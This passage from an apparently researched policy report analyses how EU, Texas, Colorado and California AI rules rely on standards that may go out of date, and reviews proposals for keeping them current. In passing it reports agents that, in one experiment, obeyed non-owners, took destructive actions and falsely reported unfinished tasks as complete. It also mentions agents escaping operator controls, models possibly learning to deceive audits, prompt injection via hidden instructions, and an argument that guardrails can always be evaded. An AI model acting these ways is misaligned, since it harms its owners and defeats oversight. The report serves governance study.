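| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline to August |
| July 2026 | The first standard is available, and an amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
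| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In February 2025, the Commission found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The risk management draft alone later received more than 400 requests for reconsideration, according to Nannini and colleagues.

The July 2026 amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another is that member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessors the Act requires. The duties would otherwise have begun in August 2026 for the first group of systems and August 2027 for the second.

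Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286, is known to have been published and cited. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and the Commission cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard sets requirements for a maker's quality management system, the procedures it uses to design, check and monitor its AI. Such a standard may become outdated more slowly than a test with a fixed score, but compliance with it is weaker evidence that a particular system is safe. The main standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, data quality and bias were still in development in late October.

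The first duties will apply about four years and six months after the request, and those for AI in regulated products about five years and two months after it. In May 2023, when the request was made, the best-known systems were chatbots that mainly produced text. Developers have since released models that reason at length before answering, agents that use other software to carry out tasks, and groups of agents that divide up the work. Some agents keep memories from one session to the next. Apps that create fake sexual images of real people have become widespread enough for the amendment to ban them.

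The cybersecurity draft had fallen behind research on attacks against AI agents by January 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that two major surveys of these attacks appeared too late for the draft's writers to use. In one such attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them starts working for the attacker. The finished standard may have gaps as a result, though the draft can still change before publication.

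The amendment mentions agents in one place, its list of the technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess. The list has a category for emerging AI, including "Agentic AI", and the Commission can add categories as technology advances. The EU may therefore designate assessors for agents before those assessors have a standard to use.

### Whether product law can handle agents

The AI Act is one of more than 70 EU product laws, which cover goods from toys to pressure vessels. Under these laws, a maker assesses a product, places it on the market and reassesses it only if it changes significantly. Nannini and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit this kind of law. An agent plans and carries out a series of actions, such as searching records, sending emails or making payments, without a person approving each step.

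The Commission's handbook on these laws, the Blue Guide, explains when updated software needs a new assessment. The update must have changed the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The hazard must also have changed or the risk increased, and someone must then supply the changed product or put it into service. This works well for an update released on a particular day, but an agent can change gradually without an update, for example by storing memories or finding new ways to combine its tools.

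Suppose a maker assesses an agent that screens job applications and finds it treats applicants fairly. Over the next year, the agent saves notes about the candidates managers preferred and starts to favour similar people. The maker has released nothing new, so it may see no reason under the Blue Guide to repeat the assessment, even though the agent now discriminates.

The Act's own rules handle this case better. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not mention updates or new releases. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts only changes that the maker determined in advance and documented.

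Article 72 also requires makers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and to check whether it still complies. EU lawmakers therefore did not assume that an AI system would stay the same after sale. The claim that product-safety methods treat a product's properties as fixed is a fair description of the Blue Guide but too strong for the Act.

The argument is more convincing about measurement. An agent's answers vary even when nothing has changed, and a maker cannot report a substantial modification that it cannot distinguish from this ordinary variation. Nannini and colleagues recommend that makers save regular records of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, compare its behaviour with the results of the original assessment, and decide in advance how much drift requires a new assessment. They also acknowledge that researchers have almost no validated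 methods for evaluating agents, partly because results are hard to reproduce. A maker that follows these recommendations could therefore still track the wrong things.

Some hazards may also fall outside the maker's monitoring. In one experiment, researchers attacked agents that had email, persistent memory and control of a computer. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, took destructive actions and reported tasks as complete when they were not. A monitoring system that relied on the agents' own reports would have missed the unfinished tasks.

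Nannini and colleagues conclude that makers cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if they cannot trace how its behaviour drifts, and present this as current law. Their reading is persuasive, but the requirements did not yet apply when they wrote in April 2026, and the amendment has since postponed them.

The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. High-risk systems put on the market before the Act's high-risk rules apply to them generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a maker starts selling the recruitment agent to private companies in November 2027, and the agent's memories later change how it treats applicants, it is unclear whether that counts as a change in design. The problem that Nannini and colleagues identify may therefore be most serious for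 agents sold just before the rules apply.

The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves makers of the first group of systems three months to use it.

### How a cited standard can change

A member state or the European Parliament can object formally to a harmonised standard that does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. Age alone is not a ground for objection. But Article 8 of the Act requires makers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an objector could argue that an outdated test no longer satisfies the law. Researchers who discovered a new hazard would first have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

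Withdrawing a standard's citation ends the presumption of conformity without banning any product, because makers can still show compliance in other ways. For biometric systems, a maker left with no applicable standard would also need an outside assessor for new assessments. Withdrawing an outdated standard's citation would therefore be useful even if no replacement were ready.

The Commission can also write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Article 41 allows this if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline and the Commission doesn't expect a standard to be cited within a reasonable time. The standards bodies missed deadlines in 2025, which seemed to make this an option, but the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider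 if the finished standards proved inadequate. Because common specifications are meant to fill a gap, the Commission would apparently have to withdraw an outdated standard before replacing it with a common specification.

Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission considers each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and it must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. These reviews can extend the law to new dangers, but they do not require anyone to re-examine a cited standard. That is left to CEN's ordinary review five years after publication, which for EN 18286 means 2031.

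A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products. When a maker assesses its own system, there is no certificate, so these limits won't apply to most recruitment and credit-scoring systems.

Article 82 lets national authorities require action, without waiting for a new standard, when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This resembles the general duty clause that OSHA can use when its specific rules fall short. Article 82 is an important protection against false assurance, but authorities can use it only after learning of the danger, perhaps through an incident or a complaint.

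### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and most agents. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. Their developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code's safety chapter promise to evaluate those models with methods that are at least state of the art. A standard that names a test and a passing score would have let a developer keep relying on Anthropic's 45 software repairs after harder tests became available, whereas the code would require it to explain why an easier test was still good enough.

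The code also has a faster review cycle than most standards. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. The amended Act requires the Commission and a board of member-state representatives to monitor regularly whether the code meets its objectives. The Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

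The drawback of the code is that it gives developers less legal certainty. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code may still have to show that its evaluations were good enough. Someone must also decide what counts as state of the art. Developers often know the most about the latest methods, which is one argument for giving outsiders a larger role, such as through a proposed EU evaluation taskforce.

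The code and the standards can apply to different parts of the same product. In a recruitment agent, for example, the code covers the underlying model, while the standards will cover the agent as a whole. A developer could test the model with the latest methods while the company selling the agent followed a much older standard. Good results for the model would then provide little evidence about hazards from the agent's tools, memory and access to personal data.

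### What outsiders can see of the committee

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies use closed meetings to write rules with legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission held the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. The inquiry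 was about the process, so its outcome is not evidence that the standards are adequate.

The Commission had told her that it held no information on the experts' affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that this right does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes.

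The committee's make-up is in dispute. Euronews (2025) reported the campaign group's count, in which companies and consultancies accounted for 55% of 143 members and civil society for 9%. The Commission cites a questionnaire by one of the committee's task groups, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two figures may cover different people, and an independent consultant could be counted in either group. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without a list of affiliations.

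Industry experts are necessary, since they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. Groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses also take part, and anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry. But a draft does not show which hazards the committee considered and left out. If a standard later proves inadequate, the committee's minutes could help outsiders work out whether the experts missed a hazard, lacked a good test for it or rejected a test as too expensive.

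### The case for waiting

Supporters of the postponement reasonably complain that without standards, a company has to guess what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and that a wrong guess hurts small companies most. A shortage of notified bodies could also have kept sound biometric systems off the market.

Safety can also be a reason to wait. A bad test that gives a presumption of conformity can be worse than no test, because it protects makers whose systems pass for the wrong reasons. Methods for evaluating agents are still immature, and standards completed by the original deadline of April 2025 would have drawn on even less experience with them. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a successful vote at the public enquiry stage, which leaves less opportunity to correct mistakes.

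These are good reasons to delay the presumption of conformity, but weaker reasons to delay the Act's duties. The presumption applies only to the requirements that a standard covers, so the Commission could cite standards for areas with reliable test methods and leave makers to justify their own tests elsewhere. That would be harder for makers and authorities, but they would not have to treat immature tests as reliable. It is also unclear when standards for agents would be mature enough, since developers may have moved on to other kinds of system by the time researchers agree on how to test today's agents.

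The postponement also gives makers of recruitment, credit-scoring and similar systems another 16 months to put them on the market before the duties begin. Under the exemption for older systems, private companies may then be able to keep using those systems outside the high-risk rules for as long as the design stays much the same, even after the standards are ready.

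## US state AI laws that rely on the NIST risk framework

While the European Union waited for new standards, Texas and Colorado passed AI laws that gave legal weight to existing guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for voluntary use. Since January 2026, a company that follows the framework can avoid liability under the Texas law in some circumstances. Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. California instead required the largest developers to write their own safety frameworks.

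### Guidance without a pass mark

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress ordered in a 2020 act, divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation governs its use of AI by setting policies and assigning responsibility. It maps each system's purpose, users and possible harms, which should help it decide whether to go ahead with the system. It then measures the risks and manages them.

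The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so it sets no level of risk that a system must stay below. Where no other guideline exists, organisations are supposed to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may select only some of the categories. NIST also warned that developers can game measurements and that laboratory results may differ from results in real use, two problems that undermined Europe's car emissions test.

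In July 2024 NIST added a profile, a companion document that applies the framework to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. These include setting minimum performance thresholds and checking that a system meets them before release, and planning regular tests of whether a highly capable model could help with weapons or hacking. Each organisation using the profile chooses its own thresholds and tests.

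This makes the profile less likely than a fixed test to go out of date. A developer that used one set of hacking challenges in 2024 can switch to harder ones without waiting for NIST to revise the profile. But if the developer keeps the old challenges, outsiders have little basis in the profile for arguing that they are no longer good enough.

The profile is also outdated in other ways. It covers only risks for which there was evidence when NIST wrote it, and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. It cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. Two years later, Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help relevant threat actors. The profile's list of 12 risks does not include AI agents taking actions nobody told them to take.

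Parts of the profile have lasted well. It suggests testing whether models can help with biological weapons, despite reassuring research on that risk. It also describes attacks through hidden instructions, which remain one of the main dangers for AI agents.

Nobody has yet established how much safer the NIST framework makes AI. NIST put off that evaluation when it published the framework, and its roadmap still lists the evaluation as a priority, along with guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances. A legislature that rewards companies for following the framework is therefore relying on a plausible but unmeasured benefit.

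### The revision in progress

NIST is revising the framework but does not appear to have published a new version. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's main page on the subject, stated in June 2026 that version 1.0 was being revised. In August, NIST's online resource centre listed a revised version as "in progress". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. The page's title reflects an executive order of September 29 that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

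Several websites report a version 2.0 of the NIST framework. For example, *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a blog post by the software vendor CallSphere, describes a draft from April 8, 2026 with a profile for AI agents. NIST's main page shows only a concept note from April 7, for a profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The post may have misreported that note. Such mistakes matter when a law refers to the "most recent version" of a document, because a company could spend months preparing to follow a version that does not exist.

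NIST has promised a formal review of the framework, with outside comments, by 2028, five years after publication. ANSI and CEN use the same interval for ordinary standards.

NIST has published newer advice on agents outside the profile that Texas law cites. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with incidents in which agents take significant actions without instructions and get around their operator's controls. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including checking that monitoring systems work and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by December 18.

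### What the Texas defence requires

The governor of Texas signed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on June 22, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Most of its prohibitions concern deliberate misconduct. For example, nobody may develop or deploy AI intending to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Developers and deployers do not break this law if their system discriminates by accident or their agent deletes a customer's records by mistake.

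The defence is in section 552.105(e) of the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). A defendant may not be found liable if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
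- through an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The profile therefore matters only in the last case. Under the statute, the defendant must have both followed the profile and discovered the violation through an internal review, though DLA Piper's summary could give the impression that following the profile is enough.

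Suppose a product team deliberately sets a recruitment tool to reject older applicants, and the company's auditors find out. The company can use the defence if it substantially complied with the profile. If it had instead learned of the violation from a rejected applicant's complaint, it could use the defence without following any framework.

The section does not require the company to have corrected the violation, and it sets no deadline for discovering it. A court might hesitate to protect a company that found such a setting and left it in place, but the wording does not clearly rule out protection. The court would also have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with a document made up of suggestions, some of which do not apply to every organisation.

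The Act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework. That presumption may rarely matter, because most of its prohibitions depend on intent rather than carelessness.

The defence applies only to lawsuits that the state's attorney general brings under the Act, so it does not by its terms protect a company against claims under other laws. Its potential for false assurance is therefore narrower than that of an EU harmonised standard. Any harm from relying on it also still lies in the future. The larger danger may be that buyers take a supplier's legal safe harbour as evidence that its product is safe.

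### Why few cases may reach a court

It is uncertain whether any defendant has used the Texas defence. The attorney general must notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing, so no lawsuit under the Act was possible before March 2026. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another, the attorney general cannot sue.

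A company that does not correct a violation faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 if it does not. Continuing violations can cost up to $40,000 a day. Most companies would presumably rather fix the problem within the 60 days than argue in court about whether they followed NIST's profile.

This makes the process cheaper for everyone, but courts may rarely have to decide whether an old framework is still adequate. Private individuals also cannot sue under the Act. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can investigate and demand a description of how the company evaluates its system, the system's known limitations and how it is monitored after release. These records could show that a company was using an outdated test, but the Act does not require the attorney general to publish them.

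### What a moving reference leaves unsolved

The Texas legislature cited the most recent version of the profile (a dynamic reference), so a revision would count in Texas as soon as NIST published it.

The Act includes no transition period, so a company that followed the old profile could in theory lose this defence on the day a new profile appeared. It could probably rely on another recognised framework instead.

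That alternative makes the reference to NIST less effective at keeping companies up to date. If NIST added demanding tests for agents, a company could switch to a framework without them. The Act does not specify who decides whether a framework is recognised or require it to be as strict as NIST's. It is also unclear whether "most recent version" applies to the alternatives, so a company might argue that an old edition of another framework still counts. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the EU's AI Act, would be an obvious alternative. Letting companies choose does help those that operate in several countries avoid running two risk programmes that do much the same thing.

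Revisions still take time to write. The profile was about a year and a half old when the Texas law took effect and is now nearly two and a half. A company can substantially comply with the profile while ignoring the October 2026 advice on agents that escape their operators' controls.

NIST can also revise its documents for reasons that have little to do with new hazards. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The instruction did not mention the generative AI profile, which the Texas defence relies on, so following it would not by itself change the defence. But the profile's 12 risks include large-scale misinformation and environmental damage, and NIST may edit the two documents together, which would change the conditions for the defence without a vote in Texas.

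The effect on safety could be small. The Texas law does not prohibit misinformation, and NIST answers to an elected government that is entitled to set its priorities. But some of the wording has a safety purpose. The framework recommends diverse teams partly because they are more likely to notice problems and new risks. NIST could keep that advice by referring only to a mix of disciplines and experience. If it deleted the advice, the most recent version of the framework would give companies less help in finding hazards.

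If NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the title of its generative AI profile, the title would no longer match the one quoted in the Texas statute, which could cause problems. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the September 2026 order does not require agencies to rewrite existing documents and that state laws continue to use "AI". But NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* was previously called the Cyber AI Profile. A court would probably accept a renamed generative AI profile as the successor to the one in the statute, and it might qualify as another recognised framework anyway.

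### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was much broader than the Texas law. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that influence hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, intended or not. Companies that met the Act's detailed requirements were presumed to have taken such care unless someone showed otherwise. For companies using these systems, the requirements included a risk management programme, assessed partly against NIST's framework.

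The Act also contained a separate defence that resembled the Texas one but was stricter.

| | Texas | Colorado, as passed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have corrected the violation? | The section does not say | Yes |
| When must it follow a risk framework? | Only if it relies on an internal review | Always |
| Which alternatives to NIST's framework count? | Any that is nationally or internationally recognised | One at least as strict, or one that the attorney general designates |

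Colorado's wording would have made it harder to switch to a weaker framework, and the attorney general could have approved a newer framework without waiting for NIST. No defendant used the presumption or the defence, because the state repealed the Act on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before it was due to take effect.

The repeal had little to do with outdated standards. Governor Jared Polis had criticised the Act's "complex compliance regime" when signing it, and companies objected to its cost and breadth, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The AI developer xAI sued to stop the Act, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The law firm Davis Polk reports that a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws joined the lawsuit in April 2026. By then, a working group convened by the governor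 had proposed a replacement.

The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the presumption. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable, and can have incorrect personal data corrected.

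These duties do not depend on a technical standard, so they cannot go out of date in the same way. Complaints and human reviews may also reveal failures that a developer's tests missed. But they come after a decision has affected someone, and a rejected applicant may have no way of knowing that a system treats a whole group unfairly. The 2024 Act would have required companies to look for such patterns themselves.

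### California's self-written frameworks

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their own safety frameworks and comply with them. In effect, it makes compulsory the kind of document Anthropic first published voluntarily in 2023. A framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and takes account of national and international standards. The law does not give companies legal protection for following NIST's guidance.

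Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A developer that raised a threshold just as its model approached it would have to explain the change publicly but would not need the state's approval. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the published framework, but a weak framework that the developer follows is harder to challenge.

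SB 53 also contains fixed numbers that could go out of date. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose a model with dangerous abilities needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed, and better training methods cut this by two-thirds over the next year. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model with about 0.67 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would not cover it.

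The legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions still fit the technology, with the first assessment due by January 1, 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, so the old numbers remain in force until the legislature amends the law.

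## Proposals for keeping AI standards current

Several groups of researchers want a permanent body to update AI standards much more often than NIST plans to review its framework. They have worked out in some detail who should do this, but have said much less about what should happen if an update is late.

### An audit standards board

An audit standard sets out how auditors should examine an AI system and the company behind it. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed audit standard can do harm as well as lose its value.

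A standard loses its value because AI systems change after experts write it. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then became able to work with images. Outside software can also change what an existing model does. Many people assumed that models that only produce text could not carry out long projects until early 2023, when a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a model to pursue plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this. Test questions can also leak into training data.

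A rule that caps some measure of risk can do harm because, when safety costs money, companies have a reason to get as close to the cap as they can. Developers that repeatedly test a model against simple audits might also teach it to pass them while it behaves badly elsewhere. Europe's car emissions test supports the general worry that companies will tune products to a test, but the claim that models might learn to deceive audits is more speculative. Manheim and colleagues also object to the growing number of overlapping standards, because nobody has the authority to declare one of them obsolete.

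One proposal is an AI Audit Standards Board that would issue new guidance as problems arose. Its closest model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which US accountants routinely ask for guidance on new issues. Under the proposal, auditors would examine how a company works as well as what it sells. US aviation regulators, for instance, ask employees about safety culture, and the Food and Drug Administration inspects drug makers regularly and publishes the results. The strictness of an audit would depend on how the AI is used, so a model that designs dental implants would face a tougher audit than one that designs car parts.

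OSHA is a poor model for the board. The proposal cites it as a regulator that draws on research and writes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases, but a letter cannot lower OSHA's limit of 100 ppm for trichloroethylene. A board that could interpret an old standard but not replace it would have the same weakness.

The board's powers are also unsettled. It might only publish standards, or it might also accredit auditors, oversee some tests and collect audit results. Manheim and colleagues leave this choice, along with funding and governance, to a coalition that would include the companies under audit. They admit that a board would not by itself prevent capture by industry. They are unclear about whether the board could stop a release. At one point they want audits to establish facts and lawmakers to set requirements, but later they want standards bodies to define tests that a model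 must pass before development or release can continue.

### A European taskforce and an auditor of auditors

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, build on the call for audit standards boards by proposing a similar body with a legal basis in the EU's AI Act. The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A taskforce of independent researchers would set standards for these evaluations, approve outside evaluators and check the results, including those from the European Commission's AI Office.

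The taskforce could be part of the scientific panel or the advisory forum, both of which the Act created. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of AI companies, which protects against industry capture but excludes many people who know the latest methods. The advisory forum admits industry experts and has CEN as a permanent member, which would make it easier to coordinate the taskforce's work with the harmonised standards.

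Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to oversee the auditors of listed firms. The body would inspect auditors' work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. To limit capture, several governments would appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

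| | Audit standards board | EU taskforce | Auditor of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Agreement among companies, auditors and governments | The AI Act | Legislation, with government approval of its standards |
| Schedule for updating standards | Continuing, with no fixed interval | For example every 12 months, or after an expert alert | Stable goals, with methods that change as AI does |
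| Consequence of a late update | None specified | None specified | None specified for the standard |

The last row shows the main gap in all three proposals. Paskov and colleagues warn that hiring rules, conflict-of-interest checks and the need for consensus could slow their taskforce, and that official standards could create a false sense of security. If the taskforce missed its twelve-month update, its old standards would presumably remain in use and carry added authority because they came from a body responsible for keeping them current.

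### When to retire a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. Developers have little reason to abandon one on which their models do well, and its creators may have moved on or run out of money. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, therefore want governments and industry panels to be able to retire benchmarks too. They offer seven criteria:

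- saturation;
- contamination, when models have memorised the test material;
- statistical bias, such as an unbalanced mix of answers that lets a model score well by guessing the commonest one;
- a high rate of errors in the questions or marking;
- a task that no longer matters or that models have effectively solved;
- assumptions that no longer hold;
- changes in the meaning of words or labels since the benchmark's creation.

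MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge published in 2020, meets several of these. San Joaquin and colleagues list it among the saturated benchmarks and cite research that found errors in 6.49% of its questions. If the official answer to every flawed question were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 93.5%. A model that scored higher would have had to match some of the wrong official answers, perhaps because it had memorised them. Some flawed questions are probably just unclear, so the true ceiling is likely higher, but a difference of one point between two strong models would still be weak evidence of which is more accurate.

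Contamination is also a risk, because MMLU's questions have been public for years. The assumption behind the test has weakened too, since exam answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do with access to email and a bank account. There is no obvious reason to retire MMLU for statistical bias, and changes in meaning probably affect only some subjects.

San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish between retiring a whole benchmark and retiring or repairing part of it. Correcting MMLU's errors would make its scores more accurate but push the best models even closer to 100%. Full retirement is therefore the better choice for judging the most capable models, while a corrected version could still be useful for small ones. If anyone uses the virology section to assess biological risk, it should be retired first, since 57% of the virology questions examined contained errors.

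Whoever retires a benchmark would publish the reasons, an effective date, advice on old results and, if possible, a replacement. Others could appeal the decision. The EU's AI Office could keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and require companies to update their published results. But the criteria for retirement have no numerical thresholds, so two panels could reach different decisions about the same benchmark.

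Replacement benchmarks also become outdated. In a partly fictional example, San Joaquin and colleagues retire much of SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and recommend SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024. Within 18 months of its publication, SWE-bench Verified could no longer distinguish Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6.

### Revise quickly or stay vague

Insurers have a financial interest in how well standards predict accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group of insurers and researchers, argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that writers of AI standards can either revise specific requirements as fast as the technology changes or use general phrases such as "best practices", which last longer but give companies and auditors little guidance.

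Their estimate of how fast AI agents are improving shows how demanding the first option is. They report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 70% between quarterly revisions, eightfold between annual ones, and more than 30,000-fold over a five-year review cycle. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a much slower one would make a five-year-old agent test badly out of date.

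Existing standards show the trade-off. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, changes every quarter. It prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and requires outside tests. ISO/IEC 42001, which will probably be revised about every five years, does not mention hallucinations. Trout and two co-authors of the report work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, so the report's conclusion favours their own product. They disclose the affiliation and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more burdensome and that its frequent changes make it somewhat hard to keep up with.

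A standard can put lasting goals in one document and current tests in another. Brundage and colleagues recommend roughly this. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) reports similar advice from Australia's Productivity Commission, which prefers outcome-based rules because technology-specific rules can quickly become outdated.

The Grenfell Tower fire shows the limits of putting a lasting goal in regulations and the tests in separate guidance. The goal in Britain's regulations remained sound, but builders followed outdated guidance. The document containing the tests therefore needs a stronger revision process than the regulations do.

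### A proof about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) makes a more fundamental argument for constant revision. Vassilev studies guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. The paper adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt written to get past them.

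Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation on strings of symbols. An organisation's policy forbids some prompts, and a "checker" confirms a statement about them only if there is a valid proof of it. In the first version of the argument, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.

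The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could confirm the statement for at least one of them, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirmed it.

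That program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write. If the fixed code took 10,000 bits and *n* were one million, the program would be about 10,020 bits long. But it would output a prompt that supposedly no program shorter than a million bits could output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot confirm any such statement once *n* is large enough, although infinitely many are true.

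The proof establishes less than Vassilev concludes. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. Vassilev infers that some prompts will evade any policy, but that step is not in the proof. A filter that refused every prompt would be finite, and nobody could get past it. The conclusion can therefore hold only for systems that must also answer legitimate requests, a condition missing from the proof. It is still plausible in practice, because there are endless ways to disguise a request and attackers keep finding new ones.

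Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second version for this case, which assumes far fewer guardrails than possible prompts. Testing every prompt is possible in principle, but Vassilev points out that the world does not have the resources to do so.

Neither version gives a failure rate. Suppose one system's guardrails fail on one attack in ten and another's on one in a million, with each attack independent of the others. Someone who tries 1,000 attacks is almost certain to break the first system but has a 0.1% chance of breaking the second. Vassilev's conclusion applies to both systems, but the difference would matter to a buyer. The proof also gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt.

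NIST concludes that developers should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and plan to recover when an attack succeeds, with the aim of making attacks too expensive for most attackers. This advice is sensible, but it rests more on experience with security than on the proof, since an updated set of guardrails is still finite. A certificate should state which attacks a system withstood and when, because no test can establish that a system is unbreakable.

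### Whether any benchmark can establish safety

Some researchers think that updating benchmarks would not solve the main problem. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that a safety test works only if a causal theory links its results to what will happen later. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics explains how speed affects crash forces. No comparable theory explains how a modern AI model will respond to a request it has never seen.

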